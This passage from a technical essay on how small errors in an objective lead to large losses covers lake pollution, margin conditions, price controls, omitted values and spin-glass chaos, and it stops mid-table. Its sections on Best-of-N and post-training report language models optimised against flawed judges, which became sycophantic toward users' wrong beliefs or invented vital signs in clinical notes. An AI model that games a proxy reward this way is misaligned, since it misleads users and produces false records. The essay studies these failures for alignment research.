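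If the error is a tenth the size but the two weights are still on opposite sides of the switch point, the loss is about a ninth as large. Shifting both weights in the first row up by 0.01, so that both favour the clean lake, makes the loss about 4,000 times smaller. Near c = 1, an error of 0.01 causes a loss of about 0.000002. There is only one peak there, because the turbid peak exists only when c is below about 0.63.

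The fourth row has no jump either, but its loss is over a hundred times larger than the third row's. The misspecification, 0.01s², is about five times steeper at the turbid peak than at the clean one, and the turbid peak has about a fifth of the curvature. The single-peak formula divides the square of the misspecification's slope by the peak's curvature, so the loss is about 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 times larger. Losses without a jump are not always negligible, even in a problem that also has a switch point.

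In the last row, a planner who uses half the true weight loses 0.006, less than half the loss from the 3% error in the first row. The percentage error in the weight is therefore a poor guide to the loss unless one also knows where the switch point is. Mäler and colleagues find the same loading as in the last row, 0.1012, when two communities share the lake and neither counts the harm to the other. This is one of two possible outcomes in their analysis, and in the other the lake is turbid.

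Because welfare contains log a, the loss of 0.013 is equivalent to cutting fertiliser by about 1.3% while leaving the lake unchanged. That is modest for a decision that triples the loading and turns the lake green. The total is small because the farmers' gain of 1.110 nearly cancels the loss of 1.123 to the people who enjoy the lake. The bound applies only to the sum that c defines, so it does not limit how much either group can lose. Similarly, employment varied where the near-rational firms' own profits were flat.

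The bound also assumes that the planner knows how the lake responds. The best clean loading is only about half a per cent below the level at which the lake flips, and Wagener warns that a slightly wrong model or a small random shock could push the lake over. Welfare falls off a cliff there, so a model that misplaces the cliff has a large uniform error at the loadings in between, however slightly it is misplaced. (In lakes with b of 0.5 or less, no later cut in fertiliser brings the clean water back.)

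### The average over many problems

The first-order loss occurs only when the gap in true value between the best optimum and another is small enough for the error to overcome. Someone who makes many similar decisions will meet such problems only occasionally, and less often as the errors shrink.

Suppose a region has many lakes with b = 0.6, and the true weights are spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.5. Every planner's assumed weight is wrong by 0.01, in one direction or the other. The switch point lies between the true and assumed weights for 5% of the lakes. The loss at those lakes ranges from almost nothing to about 0.03 and averages about 0.015. Averaged over all the lakes, the loss from jumps is 5% of 0.015, or 0.00075. If the errors were ten times smaller, the choice would jump at only 0.5% of the lakes, and the average loss at those lakes would be 0.0015. The overall average would be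 0.0000075, which is a hundred times smaller, so the average loss is again second-order in the size of the error.

In general, let D be the true height of one peak minus the true height of the other. Across many problems, D has a density f, so the chance that D falls in a narrow interval near zero is about f(0) times the interval's width. The misspecification shifts this difference by Z, so the optimiser acts on D + Z. Assume that Z is independent of D.

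Take one positive value of the shift, z. It causes a mistake if D lies between −z and 0, because the second peak is then truly higher but looks lower. The chance of this is about f(0)z. The loss is the size of D, which is spread evenly between 0 and z and so averages z/2. Multiplying the two gives f(0)z²/2, and a negative shift gives the same answer. Averaging over all possible shifts,

expected loss ≈ f(0) E[Z²] / 2,

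where E[Z²] is the average of Z squared. In the region of lakes, f(0) is about 1.67 and Z is about 0.03 in either direction, so the formula gives 0.00075 again.

As the error shrinks, the average distance the chosen policy moves shrinks in proportion to the error, while the average loss shrinks with the square of the error. The distance shrinks more slowly because a smaller error makes a jump less likely but no shorter. A single smooth peak gives the same two rates. Averaged over many problems, near-ties increase both the distance and the loss without changing how they scale.

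That is good news for an agency with thousands of lakes, but less so for the planner of one lake close to the switch point, or for anyone whose single choice will apply everywhere. If all the lakes in the region had true weights of about 0.37 and all the planners copied the same wrong figure from a handbook, they would all make the same mistake.

*Filtered ANN as a Phase Transition* (Mandarapu and Kunkunuru, 2026) measured this pattern in database searches. A shop's database might look for the ten products most similar to a picture, but only among shoes under $100. It can filter the products and then search, or search first and then discard those that fail the filter. With limited computing time, filtering first works better when few products pass, and searching first when many do, so the database has to estimate the share that will pass. The loss is the fraction of the true ten best matches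 it misses by choosing the worse method.

On artificial collections of up to ten million items and on a standard collection of a million image descriptors, the losses clustered around the point where the two methods tie. They were about 290 times higher there than elsewhere, where they averaged 0.0005. The width of the affected region and the largest loss inside it both grew in proportion to the error in the estimate. On a graph, the loss forms a triangle with that width and height. The triangle's area gives the average loss over evenly spread searches, so this average shrinks with the square of the error.

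Mandarapu and Kunkunuru acknowledge that part of this follows from how their database chooses, since a rule with a threshold can only go wrong near the threshold. They therefore also tried misplacing the threshold by 20% to 40%. Maximum losses of 0.13 to 0.34 then remained near the boundary even when the estimate of the share was perfect, because the error was in the rule that used the estimate.

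### Margin conditions

Statisticians have studied the same problem since the 2000s, usually in the form of decisions based on data. They call an assumption about the rarity of near-ties a margin condition. In its usual form, there are constants C and α such that, for every small t,

P(0 < gap ≤ t) ≤ C tᵅ.

The left side is the chance that a randomly drawn problem has a gap of at most t. Exact ties don't count, because choosing either option loses no value. A larger α means near-ties are rarer.

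The condition combines directly with the 2δ bound. Suppose there are two options and neither estimate is off by more than δ. A mistake can happen only when the gap is at most 2δ, and it then costs at most 2δ. The average loss is therefore at most

2δ × C(2δ)ᵅ = C(2δ)¹⁺ᵅ.

When α = 0, the condition does not restrict near-ties, and the loss is first-order in δ. When α = 1, the loss is second-order, as in the region of lakes. If every problem has a gap of at least some fixed size, the loss is zero once 2δ is smaller than that size.

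The case α = 1 is common, and *Active Learning For Contextual Linear Optimization* (2023) gives the geometric reason for problems where an option's cost is a weighted sum and the weights vary from case to case. Two given options tie only when the weights lie on a certain flat surface, such as a line in two dimensions or a plane in three. Near-ties fill a slab around that surface, and the slab's volume is proportional to its thickness. So if the weights have a bounded density, the chance that they fall in the slab is at most proportional to its thickness.

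Hu, Kallus and Mao (2020), in *Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization*, give an example in which a decision-maker picks z between −1 and 1 to minimize Xz, where X is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. The best choice is −1 when X is positive and 1 when X is negative. The decision-maker believes the objective is (X − θ)z, and so chooses wrongly whenever X lies between 0 and θ. For positive θ, this happens with probability θ/2, and a wrong choice raises the true objective by 2X, which averages θ, so the average loss is θ²/2. For θ = 0.1 this is 0.005, whereas their version of the 2δ bound, which uses the average size of the error, gives an upper limit of 0.2.

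If the decision-maker estimates θ from n observations with noise of variance σ², the average loss is σ²/(2n). The loss falls in proportion to 1/n, while the typical error in the estimate falls only in proportion to 1/√n. Hu and colleagues simulated the example 500 times at each of many sample sizes between 32 and 2,048, and found that the loss fell in proportion to n^(−1.02).

They also prove that no method can guarantee a rate faster than 1/√n if the problem can be arbitrarily difficult. The two results are compatible because the worst problem changes with the sample size. For every n, some problem has a gap too small for n observations to resolve, but no single problem stays that hard as the data accumulate. The same was true in the polynomial table, where the true b had to shrink along with the error to keep the loss first-order.

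Hu and colleagues drew on earlier work on classification, the task of deciding which of two groups an item belongs to. A simple method is to estimate the probability that the item belongs to the first group and check whether it is above one half. *Fast learning rates for plug-in classifiers* (Audibert and Tsybakov, 2007) shows that this method does better than researchers had expected under a margin condition, which limits how often the probability is close to one half. The paper disproves a conjecture that the excess error could fall no faster than 1/n, where n is the sample size. It proves faster rates, which it calls super-fast, for problems in which these near-ties are rare enough.

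*Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning* (Farahmand, 2011) extends the argument to agents that make a series of decisions. Reinforcement learning trains an agent to collect as much reward as possible over time, often by estimating how much future reward each action will bring. Practitioners had noticed that agents often perform almost perfectly while these estimates are still poor. Farahmand explains that the estimates need only be accurate enough to put the actions in the right order, and that where the gap between the actions' true values is tiny, a wrong order loses little reward.

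Farahmand tested this on an agent walking along a chain of 500 positions. As the computation went on, the performance loss shrank roughly in proportion to the estimation error raised to the power 1.85, close to its square. The proof covers only two actions, and its bound on the loss includes an extra factor because a mistake at one step can lead the agent into places where it makes more mistakes. In one version the factor is 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight the agent gives to reward one step later relative to reward now. For the chain, γ was 0.95, so the factor was 20.

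All these averages depend on errors being unrelated to the gaps, or on no error being large. If only the average size of the errors is known, the guarantee is weaker, because the errors may be concentrated on exactly the problems where they do harm. Suppose an error reverses every comparison in which the true difference D is smaller than t, and leaves all the others alone. Reversing a comparison takes an error at least as large as the difference. With a density of f near zero, the average squared error needed is

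2f ∫₀ᵗ u² du = (2/3) f t³,

and the average loss is

2f ∫₀ᵗ u du = f t².

The loss is then proportional to the average squared error to the power 2/3, or equivalently to the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) to the power 4/3. If the typical error falls to a tenth of its original value, the loss falls to about 1/22, compared with 1/100 when errors and gaps are independent. Farahmand derives a bound with the same power. *Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability* (2026) also derives a limit on the loss from a limit on the average squared error, by treating near-ties and clear decisions separately.

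Errors may well concentrate in this way when someone wants to influence the decisions. A fertiliser company with a limited lobbying budget would spend it on the few lakes where a slightly lower weight would change the plan, rather than on lakes where the planner's choice is already clear.

The statistical results also assume that the error shrinks as data accumulate. Hu and colleagues require that the decision-maker's model be able to represent the true relationship, and they call it essentially hopeless to expect the loss to vanish otherwise. They simulated trips across a grid of roads whose travel costs depended on the conditions in a complicated way. The planner's loss approached zero as the data grew when the model was flexible. A model limited to straight-line relationships retained some error, and even the best routes it could produce could be poor.

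## When does a small error cause a loss that does not shrink with it?

If an objective is wrong by at most δ on every option, choosing the option it ranks highest loses at most 2δ. The loss can therefore stay large as the error shrinks only if the error is measured in another way. People who write an objective rarely know its largest error, because they would have to check every option to find it. They are more likely to know its error on their data, or how much they have changed it since it last worked well. Both can be tiny even if the objective is badly wrong about one option.

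### Small on average

Suppose an assistant can give a careful answer with a true value of 0.9 or a slick, false one with a true value of 0. The objective rates the careful answer correctly but gives the false one a score of 1. The optimiser therefore chooses the false answer and loses 0.9 in true value. The objective's average error is taken over some set of options, such as the answers in the training data. If one in a thousand of those answers is false, the average error is 0.001, and if one in a million is false, it is 0.000001. The loss is 0.9 in both cases.

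The average error does limit the loss, but only in combination with a second number. Write μ(x) for the share of the data that option x makes up, and ē for the average size of the error. The loss is at most e(y) − e(x*), as before, and so at most |e(y)| + |e(x*)|. These two errors contribute μ(y)|e(y)| + μ(x*)|e(x*)| to ē, which gives

W(x*) − W(y) ≤ ē × max{1/μ(y), 1/μ(x*)}.

The last factor is a coverage ratio, which is how often a policy picks an option divided by how often that option appears in the data. With one false answer in a thousand, the ratio is 1,000 and the average error is 0.001, so the bound allows a loss of up to 1.

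*Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) defines coverage for a policy that acts in many situations as the average of 1/p across those situations, where p is the probability that the data contain the policy's action. A few situations can dominate this average. If p is one half in 99% of situations but one in a million in the other 1%, the coverage is about 10,000.

The bound also involves the truly best option x*, because an objective can underrate a good option that the data rarely contain. If the data never contain it, the ratio is infinite. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) makes the same point about agents that learn from a fixed pool of examples. If the pool omits a feature that the best policy uses, no choice of examples to label can make up for it.

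Better algorithms cannot remove the ratio. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) study systems that draw answers from a language model and use an imperfect reward model to choose among them. They measure the reward model's average squared error ε² on the language model's ordinary answers. They prove that every method of choosing loses at least ¼√(Cε²) on some problem, where C is the coverage of a good policy. If the average squared error is 0.001 and C is 1,000, no method can guarantee a loss below 0.25.

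How much a system loses depends on how hard it searches. The simplest method, Best-of-N, draws N answers and returns the highest-scoring one. In the assistant example, it returns the false answer whenever at least one of the N answers is false.

| Answers drawn | Chance of returning the false answer | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.0009 |
| 10 | 1% | 0.009 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.086 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.57 |
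| 5,000 | 99.3% | 0.89 |

The objective and its average error are the same in every row of the table. Huang and colleagues prove that the worst-case loss of Best-of-N grows roughly as √N times the typical error. When they tried the method on school mathematics problems with a weak reward model, accuracy rose and then fell as N increased. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) bounds the loss using the largest error instead. That error is 1 in every row, so the growing loss is consistent with the 2δ bound.

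Training can have the same effect as a long search. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) models training as multiplying an output's odds by e^(βγ), where γ is how much higher the output scores than the alternative and β is the strength of the training pressure. An overrated output that scores 1 point higher and starts at one in a thousand makes up half of all outputs once β reaches 6.9. If it starts at one in a million, β has to reach 13.8. Making the output a thousand times rarer therefore cuts the average error by a factor of a thousand but only doubles the β needed for it to make up half of all outputs.

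In one experiment, a language model answered trivia questions after a user had stated a wrong belief. Before optimisation, it gave the user's wrong answer 3.1% of the time. The same model, prompted to reward agreement with the user, also acted as judge, and optimising against this judge raised the rate to 37.7%. The researchers then corrected the judge's score on 256 answers drawn from the original model. The rate stayed above 33% because 97% of those answers were right and so provided no information about the judge's mistake.

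A second experiment used a model that writes clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. The judge gave higher scores to complete notes, so it overrated notes with invented vital signs such as blood pressure. Before training, 1.6% of notes contained three or more invented vital signs. Dandapanthula and colleagues revised the judge's instructions after checking eight ordinary notes, but training against the revised judge still raised the figure to 19.8%. The notes' overall quality, as rated by a stronger language model rather than by physicians, fell from 0.651 to 0.563 on a scale from 0 to 1.

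### A tie in the objective but not in welfare

A large error can also go unnoticed because the optimiser happens to choose correctly. *Dual-Frontier* (2026) gives an example with two actions whose true values are 2β and 0, while the agent's model assigns β to both. Each estimate is wrong by β, but the agent loses nothing if it breaks the tie in favour of the better action. If it picks the other action, it loses 2β, the most that the uniform bound allows.

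Suppose β = 0.5 and the objective favours the better action by a millionth. The optimiser then chooses correctly, so the results alone give no sign of an error. If an update lowers that action's score by two millionths, the optimiser switches to the other action and loses 1. An update a thousand times smaller would cause the same loss if the two scores were a thousand times closer. The loss does not shrink with the change in the objective because the change only determines when an existing error starts to matter. In the lake example, the loss from a jump was small because the two policies were almost equally good in reality as well as in the planner's calculation.

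A theorem about price controls has this structure. Suppose a fuel company supplies a city and a village, and the law caps the price at $1 a litre. City buyers value the first litre at $5, and the value of a further litre falls by 40 cents for every thousand litres delivered. Village buyers value the first litre at $3, and the value falls by 20 cents per thousand. At $1, buyers in each place want 10,000 litres, but the company has only 12,000 in total.

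Without the cap, buyers in the place with less fuel would offer more, and the company would divert deliveries there until the prices matched. The city would get about 7,300 litres and the village about 4,700, for a total value to buyers of about $37,700. Under the cap, every litre earns $1 wherever it goes, so the company considers only delivery cost. If the city is cheaper to reach, even by a hundredth of a cent per litre, it gets 10,000 litres and the village gets 2,000, for a total value of $35,600. If the village is cheaper by the same amount, the quantities swap and the value falls to $29,200. The company saves 80 cents by switching, while buyers lose $6,400. If the cost difference were ten times smaller, the company would save 8 cents, but buyers would still lose $6,400.

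Albrecht, Tabarrok and Whitmeyer (2026), in *Chaos and Misallocation under Price Controls*, prove the general result, which they call the Chaos Theorem. (By chaos they mean disorder, not the mathematical theory of that name.) It applies to any number of markets, under these conditions:

- The available supply is less than total demand at the capped price, and it is not exactly enough to fill some group of markets.
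- Delivery costs tie, so that two plans differing in only two markets are equally cheap.
- Small changes in delivery costs are possible that leave supply and demand alone.
- The two plans have different total values for buyers.

When two delivery plans are nearly tied, an arbitrarily small, smooth change in costs can make the company switch from one to the other. The switch can raise or lower welfare by the same fixed amount, however small the change in costs. What buyers want doesn't affect which way the company switches, because its objective ignores their preferences.

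The theorem is consistent with the 2δ bound. At the tie, the company's objective ranks two plans equally even though their values to buyers differ by $6,400, so it must misstate the value of at least one plan by $3,200 or more. That error existed before the jump, even if the company was following the better plan.

Deliveries jump all at once only if the cost of each extra litre stays constant. If that cost instead rises by a hundredth of a cent for every thousand litres sent to a place, deliveries change continuously, but they still swing from one extreme to the other as the city goes from 0.08 cents cheaper to 0.08 cents more expensive. Contracts can also hold deliveries in place, but Albrecht and colleagues estimate that fixing half of supply in its old pattern would only halve the loss.

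The paper applies the theory to the American petrol shortage of 1974, when prices were controlled and supply was about 9% short. In February, more than 90% of surveyed filling stations in Connecticut and Massachusetts were rationing fuel or had run out, while stations in Idaho, Montana, Utah, Hawaii and Wyoming reported no problems. The paper estimates that sending fuel to the wrong places caused a loss one to nine times as large as the loss from the shortage itself. The theory predicts this uneven pattern, but the survey cannot show that tiny cost differences produced it, because regulators and long-standing contracts also influenced deliveries.

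### A value left out of the objective

The fuel company's objective left out how much buyers valued the fuel. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, analyse what happens when an objective leaves out something people value and the optimiser pursues it to the end. Their model describes the world by a list of L attributes, and makes these assumptions:

- Human utility, which plays the part of true welfare, is continuous and rises whenever any attribute rises.
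- Resources are limited. A cost function, which also rises with every attribute, must stay at or below zero.
- Each attribute has a lower bound.
- The agent's objective rises with each attribute it mentions, but it mentions fewer than L of them.
- The agent changes the world continuously and eventually brings its objective as close as possible to the highest attainable value.

Their first theorem is that if the state of the world converges, every attribute the objective doesn't mention ends at its lower bound. Otherwise the agent could lower that attribute a little further without reducing its objective, and use the freed resources for an attribute the objective mentions.

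Their example is a system that recommends content. People care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and utility is the sum of the four. The squares of these attributes can add up to at most 100, and suppose none can fall below zero. The best outcome then sets each to 5, for a total of 20. A system told to maximise only revenue and engagement quality raises both to about 7.1 and lets the other two fall to zero. Utility is then about 14.1, lower than in many of the states where the system might have started.

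The second theorem gives conditions under which the damage has no limit. For any level of utility, the feasible states at least that good must form a compact set. Loosely, a large enough change in any direction must either be infeasible or push utility below that level. Then, for any incomplete objective and any level of utility, however low, the agent will eventually push utility down to that level or below if some attribute missing from the objective has a low enough lower bound.

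A term left out of the objective can be small at the best plan. In an invented example, a town divides a budget of 10 between ordinary services, x, and water testing, z. True welfare is x − 0.01/z, where 0.01/z is the harm from contaminated water. The best plan spends 0.1 on testing and gives welfare of 9.8. The harm is then only 0.1, so an official might leave it out of the objective as a detail. An optimiser that maximises x alone cuts testing to the legal minimum.

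| Legal minimum for testing | True welfare | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 9.75 | 0.05 |
| 0.01 | 8.99 | 0.81 |
| 0.001 | −0.001 | 9.8 |
| 0.0001 | −90 | 99.8 |

The omitted term is small at the best plan, where people might think to measure it, but very large where the optimiser settles. Spending less on testing always looks better, so the error doesn't depend on a second peak. The loss depends as much on the lower bound as on the omission. With that bound fixed at 0.001, making the harm a hundred times smaller would reduce the loss from 9.8 to about 0.08. The theorem permits unlimited losses because the lower bound can be set as low as necessary after everything else is fixed.

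Critics have mostly questioned the assumptions. A NeurIPS 2020 reviewer listed the continuous and strictly increasing utility function among the paper's unjustified assumptions. On the forum LessWrong, vojtakovarik accepts that assumption but objects to a cost function that rises with every attribute, because it rules out changes that benefit everyone. If two neighbours abandon a plan to burn down each other's houses, both are better off and both save effort, but the model does not allow such an option. On this view, the harmful trade-offs are built into the model. Someone replying on the same page agrees that this is possible in some cases, but argues that costs do rise in most cases of interest, because better outcomes take more computation and therefore more energy. The same reply concedes that costs rise so slowly that improvements can easily outweigh them.

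The objection applies most to the model's description of the early stages of optimisation, when there is plenty of waste to remove. vojtakovarik agrees that once every resource is used perfectly, an agent can gain only at someone else's expense. The theorems describe that final stage but do not show how soon an agent would reach it.

One of Neth's two objections to the compactness condition, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, is that the condition can hold without harm resulting, because the lower bounds may be high enough to prevent it. Neth's example has two features, happiness x and beauty y, neither of which can be negative. Utility is x + y, and resources require 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The best state has both at about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. An optimiser that counts only happiness ends with x at about 4.25 and y at 0. If both started at 3, utility falls from 6 to 4.25. If both started at 2,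 utility rises from 4 to 4.25, so optimising the incomplete objective is better than doing nothing, even though the compactness condition holds.

The other objection is that the condition excludes any utility function with a lowest possible value. Passing Neth's x + y through an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1 leaves the ranking of states unchanged, and the optimiser makes the same mistake, but the theorem no longer applies. The loss is then limited, but it can still be large and permanent.

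Neth proposes two replacements. Under Minimal Balance, every truly best state keeps some unmentioned feature above its minimum, so maximising the incomplete objective must miss the optimum. Actual Balance, which is stronger, requires that some unmentioned feature is currently above its minimum and that every attainable state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the current one. When Actual Balance holds, maximising the incomplete objective leaves people worse off than when they started. In Neth's example, Actual Balance holds if both features start at 3 but fails if both start at 2.

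These conditions allow for limited harm and account for the lower bounds. But Actual Balance comes close to assuming the conclusion it supports. The first theorem already establishes that the unmentioned features end at their minimum, and Actual Balance adds that this outcome is worse than the present. Whether that is true has to be settled case by case, and the wider dispute over human values depends partly on how often it is.

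### A small weight on an unlimited quantity

An objective can include everything that matters and still fail if one weight is slightly wrong. If the weight on a quantity z is wrong by η, the misspecification is ηz. If z is unbounded above, so is the uniform error, however small η is.

Suppose a program decides how many promotional messages to send. Each message annoys people less than the one before, and true welfare is −ln(1 + z) for z messages, so the best number is zero. The objective wrongly credits each message with a small value η:

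J(z) = ηz − ln(1 + z).

For small η this function falls at first, because each early message does more harm than the credit for it offsets. It rises later, because each further message does less harm but earns the same credit. So its two peaks are at zero and at the largest number of messages the program can send. The choice jumps from zero to that largest number when η exceeds ln(1 + z)/z, with z set to the largest number.

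| Most messages possible | Credit per message at the switch point | Loss after the jump |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0069 | 6.9 |
| 1 million | 0.000014 | 13.8 |
| 1 billion | 0.00000002 | 20.7 |

As the range grows, a smaller error is enough to cause the jump, and the loss gets larger. A small enough error is harmless if the number of messages has a fixed limit, but without a limit, any positive credit leads the program to send more and more, and the loss grows without end. Whether an error in the weight is harmful therefore depends mainly on its size multiplied by the largest quantity the optimiser can reach. That product may increase when the optimiser gains new abilities, even if the objective stays the same.

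*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies a related problem in language model training, in which the error itself can take extreme values. The training rewards a high score and penalises departures from the original model's behaviour. An error is heavy-tailed if its extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential curve falls. Suppose the score for one output is too high by ten million. If the model produces that output once in a million times, the error adds 10 to the average score. The penalty is tiny because the change is so rare, and the model otherwise behaves as it did before. Kwa and colleagues prove that with heavy-tailed errors, some policies get arbitrarily high scores this way while being no more useful than the original model.

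Kwa and colleagues show that relaxing the penalty raises true utility without limit if true utility has no upper limit and the errors are light-tailed and independent of it. Their tests on two open reward models were consistent with light tails, which is mildly reassuring about those models, but they doubt that errors are independent of utility in practice. They note that a bounded reward rules out the heavy-tailed failure.

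El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also find that the tail of the error distribution determines whether pursuing a measure too hard is useless or harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) adds that the result also depends on how the error and the goal vary together. In one of its cases, large errors tend to occur where the goal's value is small, so selecting for a high score drives that value towards zero.

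### A mistake that cannot be undone

In all the cases so far, the loss stops growing once someone discovers the error and corrects the objective. If a wrong policy loses 1 unit of value a year, correcting the error after two years instead of ten prevents a loss of 8 units. An error can therefore also be small in the sense that it is brief, but this limits the loss only if the error's effects end when the error does.

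In Wagener's version of the lake model, if b, the rate at which phosphorus settles into the sediment, is 0.5 or less, a turbid lake stays turbid even if farmers stop using fertiliser.

Suppose the true value of b is 0.49 and the lake's weight c in welfare is 1. The earlier formulas give a best loading of 0.0641 and a threshold of 0.0645, above which a clean lake turns turbid. A planner who overestimates b by 1%, at 0.495, chooses a loading of 0.0655 and expects the lake to stay clean. Instead, the phosphorus concentration climbs from about 0.26 to 1.60.

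The planner then learns the true value of b. If the lake had b = 0.52, cutting the loading below about 0.02 would eventually clear the water, and farmers could later return to a higher loading. With b = 0.49, the concentration in a turbid lake stays at about 1.22 even with no fertiliser. The best remaining policy is to accept the turbid lake and use a loading of 0.076, which gives welfare of −5.28 a year instead of −2.82. This loss of about 2.5 is as large as the loss from cutting fertiliser by more than 90% with a clean lake, and it recurs every year even though the objective is now correct.

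Because the planner misplaced the point at which the lake flips, the uniform error was large here too, about 2.5 a year at a loading of 0.0655. (The model considers only fertiliser. Wagener notes that removing fish can help to restore some real lakes, though others stay turbid for good.)

The timing of a correction matters as well as its accuracy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a person who keeps replacing an incomplete objective can ensure steady improvement, but only if the agent wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough between corrections. For this lake with b = 0.49, the second condition means that the planner must discover the mistake and stop all fertiliser before the concentration passes about 0.82, because after that stopping no longer clears the lake.

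## How common are near-ties between very different solutions?

The lake planner chooses a single number, and the two peaks of its objective are close in height only when the weight c is near 0.366. Near-ties are much more common when a choice has many interacting parts, as with a power system or a trained model. The number of options is then enormous, and very different combinations of parts can be almost equally good.

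### Why interacting parts produce near-ties

Suppose a manager divides Ann, Ben and Cat between two teams, and may leave one team empty. Each pair has a score, positive if they work well together and negative if they don't. The value of a split is the total score of the pairs on the same team minus the total score of the pairs on different teams. Ann and Ben score 1.0, Ben and Cat 0.9, and Ann and Cat −0.8.

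| Split | Value |
|---|---|
| All together | 1.1 |
| Cat apart | 0.9 |
| Ann apart | 0.7 |
| Ben apart | −2.7 |

No split suits every pair, because Ben works well with two people who work badly with each other. Physicists call such a conflict frustration. The manager's best choice disappoints the pair with the weakest score, but disappointing the next weakest instead lowers the total by only 0.2. If Ann and Cat scored +0.8, there would be no frustration. Keeping everyone together would then be worth 2.7 and the next best split −0.7, a gap of 3.4 instead of 0.2. Among 100 people with random scores, about 81,000 trios are frustrated.

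The same problem arises in spin glasses, magnetic materials whose atoms act as tiny magnets, or spins, that point up or down. Each coupling between two spins favours either the same direction or opposite directions, and the ground state is the arrangement with the lowest energy. Newman and Stein (2021), in *Ground State Stability and the Nature of the Spin Glass Phase*, vary one coupling and hold the others fixed. Every coupling has a critical value, or switch point, at which a group of spins overturns. They call the coupling's distance from this value its flexibility. For Ann and Cat the critical score is −0.9, so the flexibility is 0.1, half the gap between the two best splits. When spins interact only with their neighbours, Newman and Stein expect that changing one coupling usually overturns only a limited group. Whether it can ever overturn spins throughout the material depends on how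 a long-running dispute about spin glasses is resolved.

When the parts don't interact, having many of them does not produce near-ties between very different solutions. Suppose each person suits one team or the other, to a degree that follows a normal distribution. The best split puts everyone on the team they suit. Moving the tenth of people whose placement matters least lowers the total value by about 1.6%, and moving the half whose placement matters least lowers it by about 41%. *Disorder Chaos and Multiple Valleys in Spin Glasses* (Chatterjee, 2009) uses this case as a contrast to spin glasses, because every near-best option closely resembles the best one.

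### Chaos in random objectives

A year earlier, *Chaos, Concentration, and Multiple Valleys* (Chatterjee, 2008) set out a general theory of random objectives. Each option i has a value X_i drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero, and the values of different options may be correlated. Options that share many parts usually have similar values, so the covariance of their values, R(i, j), measures how alike options i and j are.

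In one example, a walker starts at a corner of a grid, moves only right or up, and visits n crossings, each with its own random value. The best of the 2ⁿ⁻¹ possible paths is the one with the highest total. The variance of each path's total is n, and the covariance of two paths' totals is the number of crossings they share.

The theory then mixes the original values with a fresh, independent set X′ from the same distribution:

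X(t) = e^(−t) X + √(1 − e^(−2t)) X′.

The values are unchanged at t = 0. As t grows, new values gradually replace the old ones, while the overall spread stays the same. The correlation between an option's old and new values is e^(−t), or about 0.99 when t = 0.01.

Let I(0) be the best option before the change, I(t) the best option after it, and σ² the largest variance of any option. Chatterjee calls a sequence of ever larger problems chaotic if t can shrink to zero while the average covariance between I(0) and I(t) also shrinks to a vanishing fraction of σ². An ever smaller perturbation then still moves the maximiser to a nearly unrelated option. (This is a different meaning from the one in the Chaos Theorem about price controls.)

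The theory rests on an exact identity. If M is the value of the best option, then

Var(M) = E[R(I(0), I(τ))],

where τ is a random time with an exponential distribution and mean 1. With this choice, the correlation e^(−τ) is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. On the grid, the variance of the best total therefore equals the average number of crossings that the old and new best paths share.

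This is easy to check for two unrelated options, each with variance 1. The covariance between the original best option and the new one is 1 if the same option stays best and 0 if it doesn't, so the variance of the larger value should equal the chance that the best option stays the same. Both are 1 − 1/π, or about 0.68. With 1,000 unrelated options, the variance of the largest value and the chance that the best option stays the same are both about 0.12.

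If one path stayed best whatever the crossings were worth, the best total would vary as much as the total of any fixed path, with variance n. It varies less because another path takes over when some crossings turn out badly. An unusually steady maximum therefore goes with an unsteady maximiser. Chatterjee makes this precise with the bound

E[R(I(0), I(t))] ≤ Var(M) / (1 − e^(−t)).

For instance, if Var(M) is 1% of σ², a perturbation with t = 0.1 reduces the average covariance to at most 10.5% of σ². A sequence of problems is superconcentrated if Var(M)/σ² tends to zero, and by the equivalence theorem this happens exactly when the sequence is chaotic.

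For the grid, Chatterjee proves that Var(M) is at most Cn/log n for some constant C. It follows that at t = 1/√(log n), the old and new best paths share on average at most a constant times n/√(log n) crossings. As a fraction of n, this goes to zero as n grows, so the two paths become almost disjoint.

The proved rate is extremely slow. Even for a path with 6 × 10²³ crossings, √(log n) is only about 7.4. Chatterjee accepts that the result proves chaos only in principle. The rate is much faster in another example, where the options are directions in n dimensions and the objective is a quadratic formula with random coefficients. The old and new best directions there are nearly at right angles once t is well above n^(−1/3), which is 0.01 when n is a million.

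Chaos does not always come from many nearly tied peaks. For example, suppose a buyer picks one item from each of 1,000 lists, and each list has 1,000 items of random quality. The best item in a list scores about 3.2 on average, and the runner-up scores about 0.3 less. As a perturbation grows, the top item changes in one list, then in another. If the lists are long enough, a tiny perturbation changes the top item in nearly all of them.

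Yet replacing every item with its runner-up lowers the total by about 300 points. That is about 9% of the best total, but more than nine times the standard deviation of an ordinary selection's total (about 32). Chatterjee counts peaks as strong only if they fall short of the best total by no more than a small fraction of that standard deviation. Having many strong, nearly unrelated peaks implies chaos, but this example is chaotic without them. The buyer ends up with a completely different selection through hundreds of small switches.

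### The value is steadier than the choice

The same model gives the loss exactly. Let X be true welfare and X(t) the objective. The formula for the perturbation also works in reverse:

X = e^(−t) X(t) + √(1 − e^(−2t)) Y,

where Y has mean zero and is independent of X(t). The optimiser sees only X(t), so the value of Y at the option it picks averages zero. If B is the average value of the best option, which is the same before and after the perturbation, the chosen option is truly worth e^(−t)B on average. The expected loss is therefore

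(1 − e^(−t)) B.

The standard deviation of the misspecification at each option is s times that of the option's value, where s² = 2(1 − e^(−t)). The expected loss is therefore a fraction s²/2 of B.

| Correlation between objective and welfare | Error relative to spread, s | Expected loss, share of B | Approximate 2δ bound, share of B |
|---|---|---|---|
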